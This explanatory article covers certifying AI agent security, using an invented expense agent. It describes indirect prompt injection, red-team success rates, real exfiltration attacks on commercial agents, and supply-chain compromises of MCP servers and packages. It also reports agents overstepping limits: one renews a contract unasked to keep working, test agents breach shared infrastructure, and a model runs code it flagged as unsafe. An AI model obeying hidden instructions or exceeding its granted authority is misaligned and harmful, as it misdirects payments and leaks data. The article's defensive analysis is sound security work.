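# Certifying the security of an AI agent's connected environment

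## What is an AI agent connected to, and what does a security certificate say?

An AI agent is software in which a trained AI model chooses what to do and ordinary program code carries out those choices using tools, which are functions or services such as a mail account, a database or a payment system. The agent's connected environment is everything outside the model that the agent reads from, acts on or depends on. Firms other than the one that built the agent usually own much of this environment. A security certificate is an independent examiner's statement that a defined thing met defined requirements when it was examined. An agent is hard to certify because its boundaries are hard to define.

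### An agent that pays expenses

In an invented example, employer F buys an agent from firm B to automate staff expense claims and installs B's software on its own servers. Laboratory A made the agent's model and runs it on A's own computers, so B's software sends A a request over the internet whenever it needs a decision. Staff email their claims to a mailbox at mail company C. A small open-source program, D, turns photographed receipts into text. Volunteers maintain D, and B's installer downloads it from a public package registry. Payments go through payment company E's API, an interface through which other programs send E requests. F has set the agent to pay claims of up to €200 by itself and to hold larger ones for a manager.

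Suppose an employee mails in a train ticket for €84. B's software sends the model B's standing instructions, the employee's message, and a description of each tool with the inputs it takes, all as text. The model cannot open a file or move money. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request, which here names the receipt tool and the file to read. B's software runs D on the file, gets back a line of text ("rail ticket, 12 May, €84.00"), and sends the model the whole exchange again with that line at the end. The model then requests a payment, and the software passes the request to E and adds E's confirmation to the text in the same way. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a request, and the software mails that message to the employee through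 C.

The model receives only a tool's description and result, never its code. If D misreads €84 as €184, the model may have nothing to check the figure against. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers, explains that the software adds each tool's output to the prompt and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. After that many calls, B's instructions are a small part of the model's input, and the rest has come from mailboxes, receipts and other people's servers.

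### MCP servers and access tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, sets a common format for connecting to tools, so B doesn't have to write a separate connector for each one. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), says MCP has become the de facto standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in that format. D is an MCP server, and C and E each run one in front of their own services.

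The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, uses a weather service as its example. The agent's software first requests a list of tools, and the server returns an entry called "get_weather" with a note that it needs a location. The software then calls "get_weather" with "New York" and receives "72°F, partly cloudy". D works the same way, with a receipt in place of a city. The specification allows a server to change its tools over time. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person should always be able to refuse a call. The NSA gives two warnings that fit D fairly well. It says that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities without anyone approving the change, and that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers.

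Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. D should therefore receive the receipt but not the employee's message or the payment. This rule governs what the agent's software sends, but D also runs as a program on F's machine, where it can open any file its user account can open unless F or B confines it. Bolin describes such a gap in OpenAI's agent, where the sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can access) covers the agent's own command-line tool, but tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

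An access token shows C and E that the agent acts for F. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission from whoever holds it, as a hotel door accepts a key card. F's administrator signs in at C and approves the agent's request, C issues the token, and B's software attaches it to every later call. A token can be limited to certain permissions. One example in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is "files:read"; a program that holds only this permission and tries to write a file should get an error naming the permission it lacks. The specification calls such a permission a "scope", which means something else in certification. A server must also refuse tokens that were not meant for it, so E should reject a token for the mailbox.

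These rules bind only those who adopt them, because authorization is optional in MCP. The NSA adds that the core specification does not require tokens to expire or be replaced. Even a valid token does not show that an action is part of the agent's job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to a document-signing service and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts. The payment service cannot distinguish this renewal from a routine invoice.

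### Indirect prompt injection

The expense agent reads mail from strangers, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads make it act for the attacker. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection with three parties, a user, an agent and an outside source. In its notation, G<sub>u</sub> is the user's task, X<sub>e</sub> is the outside content the agent consults, and M<sub>a</sub> is the part of that content the attacker controls, so M<sub>a</sub> ⊂ X<sub>e</sub>. The attacker doesn't need to change G<sub>u</sub>, the model or the agent's code. The agent should treat all of X<sub>e</sub> as data. The attack works when M<sub>a</sub> steers the agent as though it were part of G<sub>u</sub>, even though the attacker has no authority to direct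 the agent.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave an early demonstration of an attack through a web page. In its mock scenario, a user asks a model about Albert Einstein, and the model fetches a long, otherwise legitimate Wikipedia page where the attacker has hidden a short comment from ordinary visitors. The comment can be short because it only tells the model to search for a certain keyword, and the search returns a longer set of instructions.

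With the expense agent, the attacker might mail in a receipt for €84 with a line of pale grey type under the total, saying that the company has changed its bank details and that this and all later claims should be paid to the account given. D transcribes the line along with the rest of the receipt. If the model then requests the payment, B's software forwards the request, and E receives a valid token and an amount well under the limit. No program has malfunctioned in a way its maker would recognise, which is one reason some designers treat the model as untrusted and put checks around it.

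An attacker can also get in through a tool. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts. The attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The logs look legitimate because the actions run under the agent's own identity. A reviewer might approve a tool like D without much scrutiny because it only reads receipts.

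### Who controls what

The six parties divide the expense agent between them roughly as follows.

| Party | Controls | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, laboratory | The model, its updates and the computers it runs on | Every prompt and tool result that B's software sends | F's machines, or anything a tool did but did not report |
| B, agent builder | The agent's code, its standing instructions, the choice of model and tools | Its own code and D's public code | F's mail and payments, unless F shares its logs |
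| C, mail company | The mail service and the tokens for it | Messages in the mailbox and the agent's requests | Why the agent made a request |
| D, volunteers | D's source code and new releases | Bug reports | Who runs D, and on which receipts |
| E, payment company | The payment API and its own fraud checks | Amount, payee and token | The claim and the receipt behind a payment |
| F, deployer | Its servers, the agent's access, the €200 limit | The agent's logs, the mailbox, the payments | The inside of A's, C's and E's systems |

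The boundaries depend on how the agent is hosted. According to OpenAI, an enterprise that runs an agent on its own infrastructure manages the credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. If B hosted the agent as an online service, B would take over the servers and much of F's current view, though F would still decide which accounts the agent may use. F has the widest view of anyone in the table, but it is still partial. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, so the deployer's logs can show a request to a tool and its reply but not what the tool did in between.

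### What a certificate is

Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a slide presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reduced the subject to four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week?

For the expense agent, an answer to the first question could be that it must pay only into bank accounts on F's payroll list. An examiner might test this by sending the agent several hundred doctored receipts and recording where the money goes.

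The answer to the third question determines whether a statement is a declaration or a certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international standard vocabulary, defines a declaration as a statement by the supplier, and a certification as a statement by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. So if B tests its own agent and announces the result, B has made a declaration, however thorough the tests. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, considers declarations suitable where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Certification may give more confidence, because the examiner has to decide free of commercial pressure. Both can be based on the same tests, since a supplier may use an outside laboratory's report to support its declaration.

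Every such statement has a scope, the part of a system that it covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however strictly the examiner applies it. Similarly, a certificate for laboratory A's model would cover only one part of the system. Even if it were honest, recent and rigorous, it would leave open whether a doctored receipt can redirect a payment at F. Existing schemes define their scopes differently, and a buyer can't tell from the logo alone what a certificate covers.

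Merkel's fourth question is about time. An examiner looks at particular versions on particular days. If D's volunteers publish a new release a day later and F installs it, the certificate describes a system that F no longer runs. Certifiers deal with change through surveillance, repeating some of the examination at intervals. They can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the requirements are no longer met, but someone has to notice the change first. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An SBOM for B's agent could show which release of D it contains and which libraries D relies on, but not whether any of them is safe.

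### The whole and its parts

Even if A, C and E each hold an up-to-date certificate, the doctored receipt can still succeed, because it passes through D and B's software, which nobody examined, and because the failure comes from how sound parts fit together. OpenAI's guide recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as individually. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they create a way for data to leak.

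A certificate could in principle cover the entire arrangement, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows the object of an assessment to be a product, a service, a system, an organisation or any combination of these. But no party controls the whole. B can open its code to an examiner and F can open its settings and logs, but neither can open A's model or E's servers, or stop A and E from changing them a week later. Certificates for the separate parts do not solve this, since each leaves the other parts unexamined. What could an examiner actually examine: the parts one by one, the connections between them, or the running agent as F has set it up?

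ISO/IEC note in their definition that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, so the employee whose €84 went astray could have nobody to claim from even if the certificate was sound. In OpenAI's guide, responsibility for the outcome lies with the person or organisation that deployed the agent, which here means F. This suits OpenAI, since it supplies models, but F did choose to connect the agent to its money. F can cut off the agent's access or lower the €200 limit, and it could repair D, whose code is public, but it cannot retrain A's model or change E's fraud checks.

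## Why is testing the model not enough?

A laboratory can measure how often its model obeys instructions hidden in the content it reads, and several laboratories publish the results. Employer F could use these figures to choose between models. But attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every model at least once. The harm they can do depends on which files, accounts and payments the surrounding software lets the model reach, and a test of laboratory A's model doesn't cover that software.

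### How often models give way

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week public red-teaming competition on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

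The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which a user gave an agent a harmless task and the attacker could write text in one place the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action and a second model scored the reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models but did not require concealment.

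Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (4.8%) fell in between. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, as the expense agent does, 3.13% against agents that work a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. Opus 4.5 was an exception, since attacks on it succeeded more often when it used a screen (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%).

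More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and with only 13 models, that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on the test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

The participants knew more than a stranger writing to F would. They saw the conversation up to the attack and the exact action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters they run by default. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the participants saw only anonymised model names.

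The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes of wording. If builder B later switches to a cheaper and weaker model, attackers may already have attacks that work on it.

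The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that models are still worth testing because they differed sharply, and a buyer who knows the differences can choose better.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection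 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacked directly through chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is how an attack would reach the expense agent.

The number of attempts also changes the result. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

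### Two hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. At p = 0.5%, the best rate in the competition, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model were F's only defence, someone who mailed in 200 doctored receipts would probably get at least one paid. Reducing p to 0.1% would lower the chance to 18%, but an attacker who sent about 700 receipts would still have about an even chance of at least one success.

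Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts differ from this in both directions. With p = 17.8%, the formula passes 78.6% at the eighth attempt, but reaching that rate took about 200 attempts in Anthropic's test. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a similar gap in an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff tried five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula gives practically 100%. A likely reason is that the chance of success differs between cases. The average would also be 80% if four of the five attacks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did. For a case that the model always handles correctly, the formula greatly overstates the risk.

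The formula understates the risk when attackers learn. CAISI and the UK institute wrote new attacks for that same model, and success rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. So once an attacker has found a text that works, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is nearer 50% than 0.5%. Builder B sells its agent to anyone, so an attacker can buy a copy, find such a text in private, and send it to F and all of B's other customers on the same day.

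### Rules outside the model

Researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and four other organisations argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the software around it. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way, assuming that any program might misbehave and limiting what each one can do. The researchers' design depends on a reference monitor, a part outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy and cannot be bypassed. The monitor, the policy, the host operating system and the isolation mechanisms form the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The researchers want this base to be small because an attacker could target any part of it.

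In the expense agent, a monitor could sit between B's software and payment company E and refuse any payment to an account that is not on F's payroll list. The doctored receipt might still lead the model to request a payment to the attacker, but the monitor would refuse it. Sending 200 such receipts would not help the attacker, because the monitor's rule does not depend on p.

The researchers take five principles from older work on computer security:

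- Least privilege: each part has only the permissions its task requires. The receipt reader D needs one image at a time and has no use for the rest of F's files.
- Tamper resistance: an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. The agent must not be able to edit the payroll list or raise its own €200 limit.
- Complete mediation: every request passes through the monitor. If the agent can also pay through a web browser, a check on E's API leaves that route open.
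- Secure information flow: the system controls where information may go after a part has legitimately read it. The agent may read F's payroll list to pay staff, but must not mail it to a stranger.
- Human weak link: designers plan for human error. A manager who has approved forty claims in a row may not read the forty-first, and an administrator may set a limit too high.

The researchers then sort eleven attacks on real products by the principles each attack broke. All eleven broke secure information flow, so the last column lists only the other principles.

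| Target | What happened | Also broke |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with a hidden prompt made Copilot collect private data and conceal it in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | A malicious website made this coding agent publish its whole file system at a public address | Least privilege |
| Devin (secret leaks) | Text on a site such as GitHub made it send stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
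| ChatGPT memories | A document or website planted lasting instructions that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | This coding agent edited its own settings file so that the attacker's commands could run | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script in the user's browser that stole the login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line AI tools | Model output carried control codes that took over the user's terminal window | Complete mediation |
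| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page steered this browsing agent into copying personal data to the attacker's site | Human weak link |
| Cursor | A planted work ticket made this code editor leak secrets, after the developer had turned off confirmations | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file made this coding agent send out secret keys inside internet address lookups | Least privilege |
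| Computer-use agents | A web page led the agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal and run it | Least privilege, human weak link |

The sorting is rough, since the researchers name four principles when they discuss the Cursor case but mark two in their table. Ten of the eleven cases come from one blog, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, so the table is good evidence that these faults occur in products people use, but poor evidence of how common each one is.

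In the ChatGPT case, one lapse by the model could expose everything a user typed in later conversations. ChatGPT has a memory feature that keeps information about a user between conversations. In 2024 Rehberger showed that text in a web page or document could make ChatGPT's Mac app write an attacker's instructions into that memory. The instructions then applied to every new conversation, even after the user had closed the page or document. They made the app display an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's words attached to the image's address. The app had to send that address to the server to fetch the image, so each request gave the attacker another piece of the conversation.

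A test of the model would count this as one failure in one conversation. The lasting damage came from the software, which let outside content into the app's trusted memory and let the app contact any server. Two rules outside the model would have limited the damage. If only the user could approve new memories, the planted instructions would not have lasted beyond that conversation. If the app fetched images only from approved servers, the invisible image could not have leaked any data.

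### What the outer layer costs

A monitor does not remove the need for a robust model. Suppose the line of grey type on the receipt asks for €199 instead of €84 and leaves the bank account unchanged. The payroll rule allows the payment because the payee is on the payroll and the amount is under the limit. Unless F adds a second check on the amount, the model's own resistance is the only defence left. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. It also points out that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool request even when the agent follows no hidden instruction.

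Someone also has to write the policy, which is harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent takes its tasks in ordinary language and the tasks change as it works. A program cannot enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive" for every case that may come up. A second model could write the policy or act as the monitor, but attackers can fool that model too, and researchers have found attacks that get past a model and its guard together. F can write down nearly everything the expense agent should be allowed to do, but this would be much harder for a general office assistant.

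People make small but important mistakes when they write policies. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before it ran many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers let "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, run without approval. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, and the attacker hid the stolen keys in that lookup. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied four open-source agents that run on the user's own machine, including the popular OpenClaw and one built with security as a main goal. Several protections failed even against attackers of modest ability. In all four agents, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, which defeats much of their purpose. Using the agents safely required careful configuration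 and detailed knowledge of the system, which many people who install such agents probably don't have.

Strict rules also block useful work. To control the flow of information, a system labels each piece of data with its source. When a model reads several sources at once, there is not yet a reliable way to tell which of them shaped its output, so the cautious choice is to give the output every label. The expense agent reads strangers' mail all day, so almost everything it produces would carry the label "untrusted", and a rule against payments based on untrusted data would stop it from paying anyone. F could let a manager approve exceptions, but the manager would then do much of the work that F bought the agent to avoid. Even the simple payroll rule would delay a new employee's claim until someone updated the list.

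The outer layer can fail too. During internal tests, agents have breached shared infrastructure with no outside attacker directing them. Critics take this as a sign that no barrier will hold against a capable enough agent. The researchers reply that the barrier in the case they examined was incomplete, because a shared service could pass requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. That seems right about this case, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a complete barrier around a large system. Still, an examiner can read an explicit rule and compare it with a specification, and tightening the rule never allows something it used to forbid. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. Checking that a monitor sees every request is a separate task.

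### What penetration testers found

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a working system, including the software and machines around the model. In 2025, a team at IBM ran two such tests on closed-source commercial agent products. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that the products had weaknesses much like those of open-source agents, despite stricter coding standards and formal reviews.

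The first product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and proposed fixes. Anyone who could open a report could attack it. The testers hid instructions in an empty link, which is invisible on the web page but remains in the raw text that the assistant reads. A developer who saw an ordinary bug report and tagged it for the assistant would unknowingly start the attack. The development team had treated the tag as the safeguard because they considered a user who applied it to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

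A second safeguard allowed the assistant to run only commands on an approved list and banned certain dangerous options. One approved command, "find", searches for files. The developers had banned the option that makes it run other programs but overlooked a second option that does nearly the same thing. The testers used gaps like this to get control of a command line on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of users' code repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

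This product also made it easy to retry attacks. When an injection failed, the assistant posted a detailed reply that the attacker could use to improve the next version. Attackers could refine their injections this way in their own repositories, where nobody else was watching, before trying a valuable target.

The second product let customers design their own agents and give them new tools. When the testers asked the model to write code that would open a connection from the host machine to an outside computer, it recognised the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A better model might have refused, but customers could also run any code directly from a debugging screen, without the model, so no improvement to the model would have closed that route. The testers also found that files from one session remained on the machine for later ones, so one customer might read another's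 data.

Public competitions have started to include more of the surrounding software. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a further three-week contest with large prizes for indirect injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Such a contest could test B's code together with A's model, but it would not cover F's own settings, such as the payroll list and the €200 limit, unless F entered its own installation.

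## How have attackers reached agents through tools and suppliers?

A doctored receipt works only if the model follows the instructions hidden in it. In several attacks in 2025 and 2026, the attackers didn't have to fool a model, because they stole the access tokens that a tool or an agent held for its customers, or put their own code into software that agents and their builders install. Attackers could reach the expense agent in these ways through mail company C, the volunteers who maintain D, or the registry from which B's installer downloads D, even if laboratory A's model behaved perfectly.

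### Tokens from a web host's MCP server

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, ran an MCP server that let customers connect their own AI assistants to its control panel, mStudio. In October 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in this server and read the session tokens of customers who used it. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so an attacker who has one needs neither the password nor the second factor. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's incident report and FAQ. According to Mittwald, each stolen token gave access to every project its owner could reach.

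Mittwald dates the first probe to the evening of 21 October, when much of the industry was dealing with a serious flaw in the web language PHP. From 23 October the attacker opened test accounts, as an ordinary customer might, and tried simple attacks. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the MCP server five minutes later. Mittwald noticed something odd on 4 November, traced it to the server and switched the server off.

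The attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald revoked all tokens and told everyone who had used the server since 27 October to assume the attacker had got in. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, adds that the company is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker copied their files, databases or mailboxes, so the public figure of 56 doesn't show how much data the attacker took.

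Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, points out that ordinary scripts are also fast and that Mittwald offered no other evidence. On the night before 12 November, attackers attacked again through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald shut down mStudio and remote access again, but said it had found no intrusion into its internal systems. A day later the MCP server was still offline.

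Mittwald ran the server and so controlled the part that failed, but Martin reports that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in the open-source MCP libraries. Mittwald had not settled this by 13 November. Mittwald didn't supply a model. Its customers connected their own assistants, and the flaw was there whichever one they used, so examining a model could not have found it.

If C's MCP server had a similar flaw, a thief could take F's token and read F's mailbox at C directly. The thief's requests would never pass through B's software, so a reference monitor on F's machines would not detect them. F could only have limited the loss beforehand, by granting a token that opens only one mailbox. Cornelißen similarly advises people who use such connections at other companies to check whether the token can be limited to single projects or to reading.

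### Tokens from the Drift chat agent

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, kept tokens that let Drift write to each client's account at Salesforce, a company that stores sales and customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export records from those accounts. Google's threat intelligence researchers said the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. They said the attackers then searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems.

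Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the attackers had been active between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its account. The identity company Okta reported that the attackers had tried to access its account and failed, because Okta accepted Drift's tokens only from a list of approved IP addresses.

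Salesloft owned and ran the agent, so it controlled the GitHub account, the cloud environment and the stored tokens. The attackers didn't need to chat with Drift, and a better model would not have slowed them. Salesforce received valid tokens, much as payment company E would if someone stole the expense agent's. Attackers used suppliers' credentials long before there were agents, as in the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, but a supplier whose agent connects to many services holds more credentials that they could steal.

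The number of victims depended partly on who hosted the agent. F keeps the expense agent's tokens on its own servers. If B hosted the agent instead, B would hold the mail and payment tokens of all its customers, and one break-in at B could expose them all.

### A mail tool that copied every message

The package postmark-mcp is an MCP server that sends email for an agent. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that the developer had added a line of code in version 1.0.16 that blind-copied every message to an outside address. The attacker received a copy of each email, and the intended recipient saw nothing unusual. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the copied mail. The attacker could benefit from this mail without breaking into anything else, but could also use a copied password reset to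 get into another account.

Techzine says the copying went on for months. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* dates it from September 2025, and CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily summary from Austria's computer emergency team, lists Koi's disclosure under 26 to 29 September. By those dates, the package had been copying mail for less than a month when Koi exposed it. Existing installations could have kept copying mail afterwards, since disclosure doesn't remove them.

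The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, which is a poor measure of victims because an automated build may download the same package many times, and one download may serve a whole company. The developer controlled the code, and the public registry npm distributed it.

Suppose the expense agent sent its confirmations through this package. The model would request a message to the employee, and the server would send it, copy it to a stranger and report success. Both the request and the reply would look correct, so a test of the model would find nothing wrong. A monitor checking the request would also approve it, because the server adds the extra address afterwards. F would have to inspect the message as it left the server. A certificate for the previous release would not have covered version 1.0.16.

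### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is a free toolkit for building agents in Python, usually installed from PyPI, Python's public package registry. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions there, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a blog post from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that both were gone by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives a time of roughly 21:20.

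Each version added a small file that Python reads whenever it starts. Python runs any line in such a file that begins with "import" as code, so the attacker's program ran on every start, even if nobody used the toolkit. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) quotes the security firm Endor Labs, which pointed out that running pip, Python's package installer, also starts Python. Even trying to uninstall the package with pip would therefore run the malicious code again.

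The program collected passwords and keys from settings, from up to 60 credential files in the first version, and from as many as 300 other running processes. It then sent everything to a single web address. On machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, it also requested new access tokens, and changing the stored passwords doesn't cancel those. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found one of these requests was malformed and would have failed, and that another firm, StepSecurity, had not confirmed that the attacker obtained any new token.

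The package has about 41,000 downloads a week. At an even rate, about 180 would fall in a 45-minute window, but many builders fix the exact version they want and would not have received a bad one. Read confirmed that the attacker's web address captured at most 50 requests. The number of victims could be lower, because one machine could send several requests, or higher, because JFrog saw the address returning errors and the attacker may have missed data from other machines that ran the program. The attacker seems to have lost some of the data by using a free service with a limit of 100 requests.

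It is less clear who controlled the part that failed. PyPI distributed the files, but Microsoft held the right to publish them. Read found no release 1.26.1 in Microsoft's public code repository, and the main copy of the code there was clean. The malicious release also lacked a source file that normally goes with each version, so the attacker may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. An examiner who read Microsoft's public code that evening would not have found the malicious code that PyPI was distributing under the same name.

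According to KBY Technologies, the second upload came after someone had restored the clean version, so the attacker could still publish after the first release was removed. As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker was able to publish. Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read has not linked the two incidents.

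Testing the model would not have helped either. The malicious program ran as soon as Python started, before any software contacted a model, and applications built on the toolkit kept working normally. If builder B used the toolkit and its installer asked for "version 1.26 or later", a customer who installed the expense agent at noon would have been safe, but one who installed it at nine that evening would have exposed the machine that holds F's tokens to the attacker. B could have prevented this by naming one exact version, although B would have had to move customers to each security update itself.

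### Add-ons from a marketplace and from GitHub

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its marketplace offers extensions that run on the developer's own computer. On 2 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that an attacker had published a malicious extension for Claude Code there. The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can send commands back. Such tunnels are useful to attackers because company firewalls usually block unknown incoming connections but restrict outgoing ones less.

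A developer's computer often holds passwords for code repositories and cloud services, so an attacker who opens a tunnel to it can reach well beyond the editor. The marketplace decides which extensions to list, and the developer decides what to install. The extension ran as an ordinary program, and the tunnel doesn't depend on which model the developer uses or how well that model resists hidden instructions.

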